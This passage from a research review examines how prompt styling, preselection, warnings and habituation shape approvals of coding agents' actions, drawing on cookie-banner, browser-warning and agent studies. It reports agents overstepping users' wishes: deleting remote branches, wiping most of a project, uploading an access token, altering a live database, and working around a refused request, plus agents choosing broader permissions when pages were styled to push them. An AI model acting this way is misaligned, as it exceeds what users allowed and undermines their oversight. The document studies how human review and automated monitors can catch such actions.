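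A preselected answer is one of two or more alternatives, and the person still has to confirm it. The radio button in the British experiments worked this way, and so does the highlighted line in Claude Code's menu. In both cases, choosing another answer takes an extra click or keystroke, and that effort probably accounts for a small part of the effect behind the odds ratio of 0.47. None of the banner experiments tested a keyboard menu, where a stray Enter can also confirm the preselected answer.

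When a person closes or ignores a request, a preset rule determines whether that counts as consent. Nouwens and colleagues found that 32.5% of the websites they examined treated something other than a clear answer as consent, such as scrolling, moving to another page or simply visiting the site. People can't see this rule on the screen, which helps explain why so many of them were wrong about what clicking the X does.

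An approval prompt can preselect approval and still treat no response as refusal. If "yes" is highlighted, pressing Enter runs the command, but if the programmer walks away, the command doesn't run. A company that describes its prompt as "refusing by default" should therefore say whether it means the preselected answer or what happens when nobody responds.

### How the effects compare

The table compares the results as odds ratios. In each row, the design disfavours one answer by hiding it, preselecting the other or giving the other a stronger colour. The odds ratio shows how much this changes the odds that people choose the disfavoured answer, and a ratio further below 1 means a stronger effect. The figures for Farronato and colleagues are approximate, calculated from the published shares and standard errors.

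| Feature | Experiment | Disfavoured answer | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Farronato and colleagues, assigned sites | Reject | 0.22 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Obstruction | The same, normal browsing | Reject | 0.30 | 0.14–0.46 |
| Obstruction | The same, assigned sites | Accept | 0.12 | 0.09–0.15 |
| Obstruction | The same, normal browsing | Accept | 0.14 | 0.10–0.19 |
| Obstruction | Graßl and colleagues, second experiment | Agree | 0.38 | 0.25–0.55 |
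| Preselection | The same | Agree | 0.47 | 0.36–0.60 |
| Colour | The same | Agree | 1.06 | 0.81–1.40 |
| Colour | Farronato and colleagues, assigned sites | Reject | 0.94 | 0.84–1.05 |
| Colour | The same, normal browsing | Reject | 0.88 | 0.78–1.00 |

Obstruction and preselection both have much larger effects than colour. Obstruction probably has a larger effect than preselection, but this is less certain. Only the British experiments tested the two side by side. The first found no clear effect of either, and in the second the intervals for the two effects overlap.

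Preticked boxes are hard to place in the ranking. Among mobile visitors to the German shop, ticking every box in advance raised full acceptance by more points than any hidden refusal did. But that design preselected many settings at once, and hardly anyone would have ticked all of them on their own. The Karlsruhe experiment is also hard to place, because its refusal link was easy to miss but took no extra steps.

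Birrell, Rodolitz and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 270 technical papers on privacy law and found a similar order of effects. They report that removing the refusal from the first screen has the most effect, raising consent by 20 to 30 points. Preselection can also raise consent significantly, but highlighting does not. The review is only partly independent evidence, because it draws on some of the same experiments. It also predates the larger American study, in which hiding the refusal raised full acceptance by much less than 20 points. Birrell and colleagues warn against applying specific results to other cultures, periods and legal systems.

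How much hiding the refusal option raises acceptance also depends on whether people can leave without answering, as many do when a banner has an X. A programmer can leave an approval prompt unanswered too, but then the rest of the task waits. If the programmer wants the work to continue and can't quickly find "No", approving is the easiest way forward.

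## Can the design of a warning make people more careful?

A browser's security warning resembles an approval prompt more than a consent banner does. It interrupts something the person was trying to do, and one answer, leaving the page, is usually safer than the other. Experiments on these warnings can therefore show whether a design protects people, as well as whether it changes what they click. Designers of warnings can also use the techniques of manipulative consent banners, such as a bright button and a hidden alternative, to steer people towards the safer answer.

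The large browser studies below date from 2013 to 2015 and tested the warnings of that time. They are good evidence of what a redesign can achieve, but not of how often people ignore browser warnings today.

### How often people clicked through

For *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt counted how people responded to 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome in the spring and early summer of 2013. The browsers warned about pages that could infect the computer with malware, phishing pages that try to trick people into giving up their passwords, and connections that might not be private. The last kind are called SSL warnings, after a protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. The table shows how often people continued anyway.

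| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Malware and phishing warnings were almost never false alarms, so those figures come close to an unsafe approval rate. The SSL figures are harder to interpret because a badly configured server can trigger a warning without any attack, so some of the people who ignored SSL warnings were right to do so.

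Earlier laboratory studies suggested that most people ignore warnings, but being in a laboratory can make people careless. Akhawe and Felt cite an experiment by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through the warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

Styling explains only part of the gap between the two browsers' click-through rates on SSL warnings. By default, Firefox remembered a site the user had accepted once, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Someone who left one suspicious site and visited another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also didn't let people bypass the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal, so its figure left out cases where people might have been most cautious. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for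 up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) reports that when Google later tried a version of Firefox's warning in Chrome, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from about 30% to 44%.

Extra clicks did not clearly deter people. Getting past a malware or phishing warning took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox, yet people clicked through more often in Chrome. Firefox's SSL warning took three clicks, and people who reached the last one went ahead about 85% of the time. This seems to contradict the American cookie experiment, in which one extra step prevented most refusals. The results probably differ because people who click through a warning want the page behind it, while most visitors care little about cookies. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision and then carry it out, however many clicks it takes. But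 they did not assign designs at random, and Felt and colleagues cite measurements in which extra steps made people somewhat more likely to heed a warning.

Technical skill did not seem to make people more cautious. In Firefox, Linux users clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings and Windows users 8.9%, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt suspect that skilled users are more willing to take risks, but they did not measure skill directly, and the pattern did not hold for every warning. If they are right, programmers who supervise coding agents may be hard to protect with warnings.

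### Which part of Chrome's redesign worked

Felt and colleagues redesigned Chrome's SSL warning in 2014. They wanted people to understand the danger or, failing that, to leave the page. The old warning discussed certificates and had two equally prominent buttons. The new text said that the connection was not private and that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords. The new layout had a bright blue button for going back, and people who wanted to continue had to click "Advanced" and then a grey text link.

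For a month, the researchers randomly assigned some users of Chrome's pre-release versions to one of four warnings. Each warning received about 4,100 to 4,600 responses.

| Text | Layout | Share who heeded the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone made almost no difference, while the new layout added 26 points. The layout cut the odds of continuing to about a third (an odds ratio of 0.34), which is within the range for hiding an answer on a consent banner. The layout both changed the colour of one answer and hid the other, so the experiment can't separate the two effects, but the banner experiments suggest that hiding the answer accounted for most of the difference. The researchers had considered yellow because safety standards use it for warnings, but people heeded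 the yellow version less often than the grey one.

The new text had slightly more effect on understanding. A separate survey with 7,537 responses showed people the wording of different browsers' warnings, all in the same plain layout, so it did not test whether the new layout affected understanding. One question asked what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking their email. With the new text, 49.2% correctly answered that a hacker might read their email, compared with 37.7% with Chrome's old text. The only other option was malware, so people who guessed at random would have done about as well as those who saw the new text. The new text also did not help people work out which of their data was at risk.

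The change in behaviour lasted as long as the researchers measured it. People heeded 37% of SSL warnings in the old design's last month and 62% after the new one came out in August 2014. Around the following New Year the figure was still 61%. However, most users saw at most one SSL warning a month, so these four months are weak evidence of how people would respond to a prompt that appears dozens of times a day.

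It is also unclear whether the layout made people more careful or only more likely to leave. Felt and colleagues did not know which warnings reflected real attacks, so they could not measure how well people told dangerous connections from harmless ones. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier redesign of several warnings in which people responded more to the new versions but were no better at distinguishing high risks from low ones.

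### How repetition wears down attention

Habituation is the drop in a person's attention to a prompt they see repeatedly. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains it as unconscious comparison. The first time people see a warning, they form a mental model of it. If a later warning seems to match, they rely on the model and look less closely at the warning, so they can miss a change in the one line that matters.

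People begin to habituate to warnings quickly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, a brain-imaging study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found a sharp drop in activity in the brain's visual processing centres the second time people saw a warning. "Polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time they are shown, held people's attention better. *Your Memory is Working Against You*, an eye-tracking study by Anderson, Jenkins and colleagues (2016), also found that people habituated less to changing warnings than to fixed ones.

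Vance and colleagues followed 15 people over five days, using a brain scanner and an eye tracker together. Each day the participants saw 20 warnings four times each in the same form, and another 20 in four variations, such as a red background or a jiggling motion. On average, people's eyes came to rest on 9.1 points on a warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention fell more slowly for the changing warnings. It also recovered partly overnight, but by the fifth day the brain scans no longer showed a significant recovery.

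These participants were lying in a scanner and had no real decision to make, so the researchers ran a second experiment. For three weeks, 102 students installed and reviewed apps on their own phones every weekday. The students thought the apps came from an independent app store. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students never to install an app that requested any of four permissions, including deleting their photos and charging their credit card, and had tested them on those four.

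At the start, students approved 13% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, this unsafe approval rate had risen to 45% among those who always saw the same warning design and 24% among those who saw changing designs. Students saw an average of fewer than five warnings a day, about a third of which listed a forbidden permission.

At the end, the students still knew which permissions were dangerous. They rated their concern about the forbidden ones at 6.0 out of 7 and about the harmless ones at 2.0. Inattention probably explains at least part of the decline, because students continued to heed the changing warnings more often. Some may have concluded that the warnings didn't matter because nothing bad happened when they broke the rule, but this was equally true of the changing warnings.

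### Delays, and making people handle the key fact

Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline over three weeks but did not stop it. Another approach is to make the risky option take longer to choose. In the *Your Attention Please* experiments, participants thought they were reviewing online games. One game seemed to need a Microsoft plug-in, and a fake installation window showed the publisher's name, in some cases misspelled as "Miicr0s0ft".

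Several versions of the window made people wait or do something before they could install. In one, the publisher's name appeared character by character over four seconds. In others, people had to sweep the mouse across the name or retype it. They could always refuse immediately. The best designs cut the share of people who chose the less safe option by up to half.

Each participant in that test saw only one such window, so Bravo-Lillo and colleagues ran another test in which people answered the same dialog many times before an important line changed. People who saw designs that delayed the risky answer were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as people who saw an ordinary dialog.

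A follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), added groups who had seen the dialog only a few times, to measure how much repetition reduces attention. With an ordinary dialog, the share of people who responded to the change fell to a third when repetition increased. Some of the special designs also became less effective, but the two that made people interact with the changed text did not. This benefit can therefore survive many repetitions, but neither experiment followed people over days or weeks, so they don't show that it lasts through months of use.

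For an agent that is about to delete a folder, the equivalent would be asking the user to type the folder's name. Typing a fixed phrase such as "confirm" takes similar effort, but people can learn to do it without reading what the agent will delete. Retyping also doesn't help the reviewer if the danger isn't in the text, as with the innocent-looking report.csv that held raw invoice rows.

Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment, found that people who get used to ordinary notifications also pay less attention to security warnings. Making the warnings look or work differently from the notifications reduced this effect. Many coding agents use the same menu to ask about harmless and destructive commands, so a habit formed while approving test runs could carry over to deletions.

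### Warnings during chatbot use

Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, tested warnings in conversations with AI chatbots. They built a browser extension that sent each reply from ChatGPT or Claude to a second model, which checked it for problems such as invented facts and overconfidence. A small label under the reply then showed whether the second model had found any. Unlike approval prompts, these labels blocked nothing and did not require an answer.

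In the first week, the extension checked the chatbot's replies to 45 frequent users but hid the labels. In the second week, it showed them. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 said the extension had made them more aware of possible harms, but their messages changed much less. After a flagged reply, users asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot 8.7% of the time when the labels were hidden and 10.8% when they were visible, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second week, 64.7% of the messages after flagged replies continued the task or changed the subject without questioning the reply.

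The change may have been small partly because the tool raised concerns so often. It flagged 44% of replies in the second week, mostly for minor problems, and users found about a third of the visible warnings they rated unhelpful. The logs also would not have recorded any checking people did elsewhere. The study had no control group, so other differences between the two weeks could have hidden or exaggerated an effect.

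The labels could also make people less careful. Some users took "No issues detected" as confirmation that a reply was accurate, although it meant only that the second model had found none of the problems on its list. An approval prompt that labels some commands "low risk" could have the same effect.

### When to favour the safer answer

Chrome's redesign and a manipulative consent banner use much the same styling. They differ in whether the favoured answer is better for the person choosing. A law requiring equally prominent buttons everywhere would prohibit both.

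Repetition can weaken both kinds of styling. Students heeded even the changing permission warnings less over time, and Berens and colleagues suspect that experience taught some people to avoid the highlighted button on consent banners. Eye-catching styling should lose its effect faster than hiding an answer, because a hidden answer still takes an extra step to reach after people have stopped looking. No experiment here tested this directly. Reviewers may also refuse less often as a long session with an agent goes on.

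A design that makes people more inclined to refuse unsafe actions also makes them refuse more acceptable ones. The fewer requests are unsafe, the more acceptable actions people refuse for each additional unsafe one they stop. In the earlier invented example, people using the original prompt approve 90% of acceptable actions and 30% of unsafe ones. Suppose a protective design moves the threshold as far towards refusal as it previously leaned towards approval, and leaves sensitivity unchanged. People would then approve 70% of acceptable actions and 10% of unsafe ones. If 20 out of 1,000 requests are unsafe, people using the new design would stop four more unsafe actions but refuse 196 more acceptable ones, or 49 for each additional unsafe action stopped.

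If half of the requests were unsafe, people would needlessly refuse only one request for each unsafe action they stopped. Protective design therefore suits prompts for actions that are often unsafe or would do serious damage. On routine prompts, it would mostly hinder acceptable work, and people might learn to click past it before they reach a dangerous request.

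## How do people respond to agents' approval prompts in everyday use?

Most people in the browser studies saw a security warning once a month or less, but a developer using Claude Code can face dozens or hundreds of approval decisions a day, according to Anthropic. The companies that make the agents have the best records of how people respond to the prompts. They have published some of these records, mostly while introducing automated checks to replace the prompts, so they had a reason to stress how badly the prompts work.

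### What the companies' records show

Anthropic published its 97% approval rate in August 2026, when it announced that new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans would start in auto mode. The company contrasted this rate with users' responses to the task plans that Claude Code asks them to approve, 39% of which they reject. Users are evidently willing to tell the agent no. But because a plan gives them much more to disagree with than a command like `npm test` does, and some may reject a plan just to get a better one, careful users could produce this gap as easily as careless ones.

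OpenAI's records give an idea of how high the approval rate could be if people reviewed well. Its agent Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections they can reach, and asks for approval when a command needs to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that can answer these requests for the user. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 went beyond the sandbox, and the automated reviewer approved 713, or 99%. In separate tests, it refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped the user's wishes. A reviewer can therefore approve nearly everything in ordinary work and still stop most dangerous actions. Claude Code's users refuse about three times as often as this reviewer does, although the two products ask about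 different actions.

In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported a 93% approval rate, so the share of refusals had more than halved by August. Users may have become less careful, but the models may also have proposed fewer bad commands, and some people who used to refuse commands may have switched to auto mode, which was new in March.

We learn more from the settings that people change. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic says this share was growing by about a percentage point a week. Anthropic also says that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow every command that runs code in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can do almost anything. Almost everyone with a rule wrote a very broad one if these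 are shares of all users, but only about half did, or a quarter of all users, if they are shares of the people with rules.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used bypass mode, which turns the prompts off. This figure combines very different choices, since it is quite reasonable to stop being asked about `npm test`. Bypass mode is on at the start of 25% of interactive sessions. Trębacz and colleagues found a similar pattern inside OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python".

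People who turn off prompts may still supervise the agent in other ways. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions, though the people who reach 750 may have been more trusting from the start. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. The company thinks experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. This is a sensible way to correct a bad approach, but it comes too late if the agent has already sent an email or leaked a password.

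### A test with a planted command

In a planted-action test, researchers show reviewers a fake unsafe request that cannot run and count how many approve it. Anthropic ran one with 1,053 testers it hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command.

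Of the testers, 143 (13.6%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%) refused the unsafe command, and the other 86.4% approved it. Auto mode's check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

The testers did little to make up for the automated check's mistakes. They refused 15% of the commands that it blocked, but only 5% of those that it missed. If the testers and the check had both reviewed every command and either could stop it, together they would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check did alone.

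About 17% of testers refused the planted dangerous command when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain this difference, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster all along.

It is also unclear whether the testers became worse at spotting danger or just readier to say yes, because Anthropic does not report how often they approved harmless commands. If they approved 97% of harmless commands throughout, their sensitivity (d′) fell from 0.93 to 0.24, and late in a session they could barely tell a dangerous command from a harmless one. If that approval rate instead rose from 97% to 99.5%, d′ did not change and only their threshold for approving commands changed. Styling that makes people readier to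 refuse could reverse a change in threshold, but people who can barely tell the commands apart would refuse harmless ones almost as readily as dangerous ones.

The planted test is stronger evidence than the 97% approval rate, because testers should have refused every planted command. But the 86% figure may not apply to people working on their own projects. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that the researchers wouldn't let anything bad happen, as participants in laboratory studies of browser warnings did.

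The test could also have made the danger easier to notice than it would be in real work. People who know they are being evaluated may take more care. The planted command also had no connection to what the agent had been doing, whereas a real dangerous command can look like a reasonable next step. In one example from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", perhaps meaning only the copies on their own machine, and the agent tried to delete branches on the remote server. In March the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases of this general kind, in which the agent went further than the user wanted.

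Anthropic did not vary the styling of the prompt, so the test can't show whether a different design would have led to more refusals. The company was also arguing for a product change. In its March article, it had been more guarded, calling auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who commented on the August announcement, agrees that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of the company's claim that auto mode resists instructions hidden in files and web pages.

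People can do much better than the testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the participants who reviewed every action, none of whom worked in software, approved only 40% of the overreaching ones. The approval rate ranged from 21% for a public post about the user's travels to 88% for a call to the airport. These participants made only 18 decisions each, read plain descriptions instead of commands, and saw an overreaching action more than a third of the time, so they had good reason to stay alert.

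Manual approval also lets some seriously harmful actions through in real projects. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect different kinds of work. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, these figures don't measure how common such harm is overall.

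### Damage reports and developers' own accounts

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* provides independent evidence from an analysis of 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports cover 13 products, and 205 of the reports are issues filed on GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. In 158 cases, the harm had already happened. The other reports describe either attacks that someone had demonstrated or weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

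The researchers concluded that the user's part in reviewing actions contributed to 105 of the reports. Automatic approval played a role in 80, uninformative prompts in 31, and both in six. Redesigning the prompt would not help where the user had switched approvals off, because no prompt appeared. In one example of an uninformative prompt, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a chain of shell commands that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result. It also offered an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can rewrite files.

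These reports show how automatic approval and unclear prompts can contribute to damage, but they can't show how risky automatic approval is, because people rarely file a report when nothing goes wrong. Some people also turn off a safeguard for one task and have problems later. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

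Research with software practitioners suggests that people approve requests without looking partly because review slows them down. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that careful review defeats the purpose of a fast tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said they stopped reviewing altogether with three hours left before a deadline.

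Practitioners also said they check some requests more carefully than others. More than three-quarters (76.6%) do so for requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so for unexpected requests. If these reports are accurate, people could approve most requests overall and still be quite selective about which ones they examine closely. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since they may come from fatigue or time pressure. An agent that learned from such approvals to stop asking would be treating tired or hurried decisions as lasting permission.

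Refusing doesn't always feel effective either. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued in a different way. Agents often look for an alternative after a refusal, which may be safe, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether Codex's alternative respected the limits they had tried to set. People have less reason to refuse a request if they expect the agent to work around the refusal.

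The largest of these surveys suggests that developers who carefully review an agent's code are no more careful than others when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approve seven kinds of action without close review. Most (64%) said they often did so for at least one kind. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code that an agent writes, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, which was not significantly lower than the 67% among the others.

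Developers who knew about the risks of agents did not review actions more closely. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. People who give agents more freedom may run into more trouble, so the gap doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless. But it gives little reason to expect that warnings alone would make developers review more closely.

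Both surveys recruited volunteers and relied on self-reports, which probably makes people look more careful than they are. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people check code that an agent had written. The participants were often very confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. People may misjudge their attention to approval prompts in much the same way, although checking finished code is a different task.

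### How the conditions differ from a cookie banner's

In the banner experiments, colour had a small effect and hiding an answer had a large one. People answer agents' approval prompts under different conditions, which could change both effects. The last column of the table is inferred from the evidence so far, and no experiment has directly compared banners with approval prompts.

| Condition | Consent banner | Approval prompt | Expected influence of styling (inference) |
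|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Often one per website | Up to hundreds a day | Less for colour, more for effort and preselection |
| Waiting work | Visitors can often ignore or close it | The action waits for an answer | More, especially if "no" is hard to find |
| Right answer | Depends on what the visitor wants | Often exists | Less for people who read and understand the request |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly the visitor | Sometimes colleagues or customers | Unclear |
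| Starting approval rate | About 60% with equal buttons | 97% in Claude Code | Less room to raise approval, more to lower it |

As with warnings, repetition should weaken the effect of colour faster than the effect of an extra step. Preselection may even gain influence with repetition, because someone who has learned that Enter means yes can press it without reading. Moving the highlight to "no" would then cause many accidental refusals until people learned the new keystrokes. A single click on "Don't ask again" can decide hundreds of later requests, so making it stand out could do more harm than making a plain "yes" stand out.

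An agent's task waits until the user answers the prompt, so hiding the option to refuse should push more people towards approval than it does on a banner they can close. People can resist the prompt's styling by working out the right answer only if they understand the request, so styling should matter most for the requests they understand least, which may include some of the most dangerous.

How people respond when others would bear the harm is less clear. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to a shared computing cluster, and another that tried to alter a live database. People may take less care when the damage falls on others, which would make them easier to sway with styling. But 30.8% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. In Wu and colleagues' study,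 however, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did. Even if harm to others doesn't change how strongly styling affects people, it makes each wrong approval more serious.

Approval rates are already so high that highlighting "accept" could raise them only slightly, but small changes can still matter. As a rough illustration, the Karlsruhe estimate for highlighting "accept" (an odds ratio of 1.37) would raise an overall approval rate of 97% to just 97.8%. In the planted test, it would raise the unsafe approval rate from 86.4% to 89.7%, eliminating about a quarter of the refusals. Hiding the refuse option, with the odds ratio of 0.22 from the American experiment's assigned sites, would cut refusals in that test from 13.6% to 3.3%. A layout as effective as Chrome's redesigned warning would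 lower the unsafe approval rate to about 68%. These effects may not carry over to agents.

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. In this mode, an automated check reviews actions, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. People will therefore see fewer prompts, and a larger share of them will probably concern risky actions. Fewer prompts should mean less habituation, so colour and protective design could influence decisions on these prompts more than on the routine ones behind the 97% figure.

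## Which changes to an agent's approval prompt have been tested, and what did they do?

Researchers have changed what an agent's approval prompt explains, how it arranges the explanation, and which actions people are asked to approve. No published experiment appears to have randomly varied the colour, order or preselection of the prompt's answers and measured what people then approved.

The closest test of styling used AI agents in place of people. In *Visual Authority Drift*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) built web pages where an agent had to choose a permission to finish a task, for example one involving photos, location or an online checkout. The agent could grant the minimum the task needed, grant more, or refuse. The task and the permissions stayed the same while the styling changed. On plain pages, OpenAI's GPT6-Luna chose the minimum 88% of the time. This fell to 64% when the page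 highlighted the broader permission, 46% when the page preselected it, and 40% when it did both. Two open-weight models fell from 82% and 72% on plain pages to 26% and 12% on pages with both highlighting and preselection. The agents still finished nearly every task, so checking only whether tasks succeeded would have missed the problem.

These results don't show how people would respond. Highlighting alone lowered GPT6-Luna's score by 24 percentage points, whereas colour on consent banners had little effect on human visitors. When the page preselected the minimum permission, GPT6-Luna chose it every time. Still, the experiment's design would suit a study of people, because it tests prominence and preselection separately and in both directions.

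### Four prompts, from a short description to linked consequences

Hossain and colleagues ran the most comprehensive experiment on how people respond to agents' prompts. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each person answered 12 requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents, or purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Some of these violations were visible in the request, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, while others depended on something the agent had done several steps earlier.

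The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. A second version added the exact details of the tool call, such as the file and the recipient. A third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's steps in order.

The fourth interface contained the same facts as the log but showed how they were related. It quoted the user's restriction, highlighted the earlier steps that mattered, and displayed their combined effect above the buttons. In the invoice case, reviewers read that the attachment had been built from raw invoice rows and that the agent would now send it to the auditor. They still had to decide for themselves whether this broke the rules.

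The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published counts, with all decisions for each interface pooled. d′ measures how well people tell unsafe actions from acceptable ones, and a more negative c means they approve more readily.

| Interface | Unsafe approval rate | Benign approval rate | Median decision time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.26 | −0.75 |
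| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 | −0.56 |
| Instructions and log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 | −0.35 |
| Same facts, linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.77 | −0.19 |

People approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with the conventional prompt and 29 of 120 with the linked one. Most of that improvement came from adding facts, since the log alone reduced the number to 39. People also answered 82% of comprehension questions correctly with the linked prompt, up from 57% with the conventional one. But they took about twice as long over each decision, rated the work as considerably more demanding, and approved 103 acceptable requests instead of 110.

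It is less clear whether linking the facts helped. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the linked interface lowered the unsafe approval rate by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the true effect could be large or zero. People decided about five seconds faster with the linked interface, though the interval for that difference barely excludes zero. With each interface, people approved 7 of 30 requests whose danger depended on a chain of earlier steps.

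This comparison comes closest to testing how presentation affects people, because both interfaces contained the same facts. But the linked version also included a conclusion that readers of the log had to draw themselves, and the comparison didn't test the buttons.

The benefit may be smaller in practice, because Hossain and colleagues' conventional prompt is weaker than some real ones. Wang, Li and Tian report that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, and Claude Code adds a plain description. Both designs are closer to the second interface, where the unsafe approval rate was 43.3%. Compared with that interface, linked consequences would lower the rate by 19 percentage points instead of 31.

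Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so reviewers had reason to stay alert. The study was also small, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance or say whether they assigned people to interfaces at random.

The linked statements that people saw were also always correct. A real product would need a software monitor to write them. Hossain and colleagues tested one separately, without reviewers. It caught 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported six as unclear. A reviewer who trusts the summary might approve a violation that the monitor missed, and no one has yet tested how often people notice a wrong summary. Hossain and colleagues mention an earlier study in which an interface that helped people find an agent's errors faster also gave them false confidence.

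The monitor also helped when it could block actions without a reviewer. Unsafe actions took effect in 6 of one agent's 120 test runs, down from 52, and in 7 of another's, down from 58. But each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

### Better judgement or more caution?

By the formulas given earlier, reviewers with the linked interface were both better at telling unsafe requests from benign ones and less ready to approve requests overall. Reviewers with the conventional prompt approved 91.7% of benign requests (z = 1.38) and 55.0% of unsafe ones (z = 0.13), and the difference between the z values gives a d′ of about 1.26. With the linked interface, the z values were 1.07 for benign requests and −0.70 for unsafe ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.77. The threshold for approval, c, rose from −0.75 to −0.19.

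Suppose a company keeps the conventional prompt but makes "Allow" brighter, and people then approve 97% of acceptable requests. No experiment has shown that a brighter button would have this effect. If d′ stays at 1.26, the z for unsafe requests would be 1.88 − 1.26 = 0.62, and the unsafe approval rate would rise from 55% to about 73%. For every 100 requests of each kind, people would approve five more acceptable ones and 18 more unsafe ones.

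Styling could also make people more likely to refuse requests. If a restyled conventional prompt lowered the unsafe approval rate to the linked interface's 24% in this way, without improving d′, people would approve only 71% of acceptable requests.

| Prompt | d′ | c | Benign approval rate | Unsafe approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, observed | 1.26 | −0.75 | 91.7% | 55.0% |
| Conventional, restyled to favour approval (hypothetical) | 1.26 | −1.25 | 97% | 73% |
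| Conventional, restyled to favour refusal (hypothetical) | 1.26 | 0.07 | 71% | 24% |
| Linked consequences, observed | 1.77 | −0.19 | 85.8% | 24.2% |

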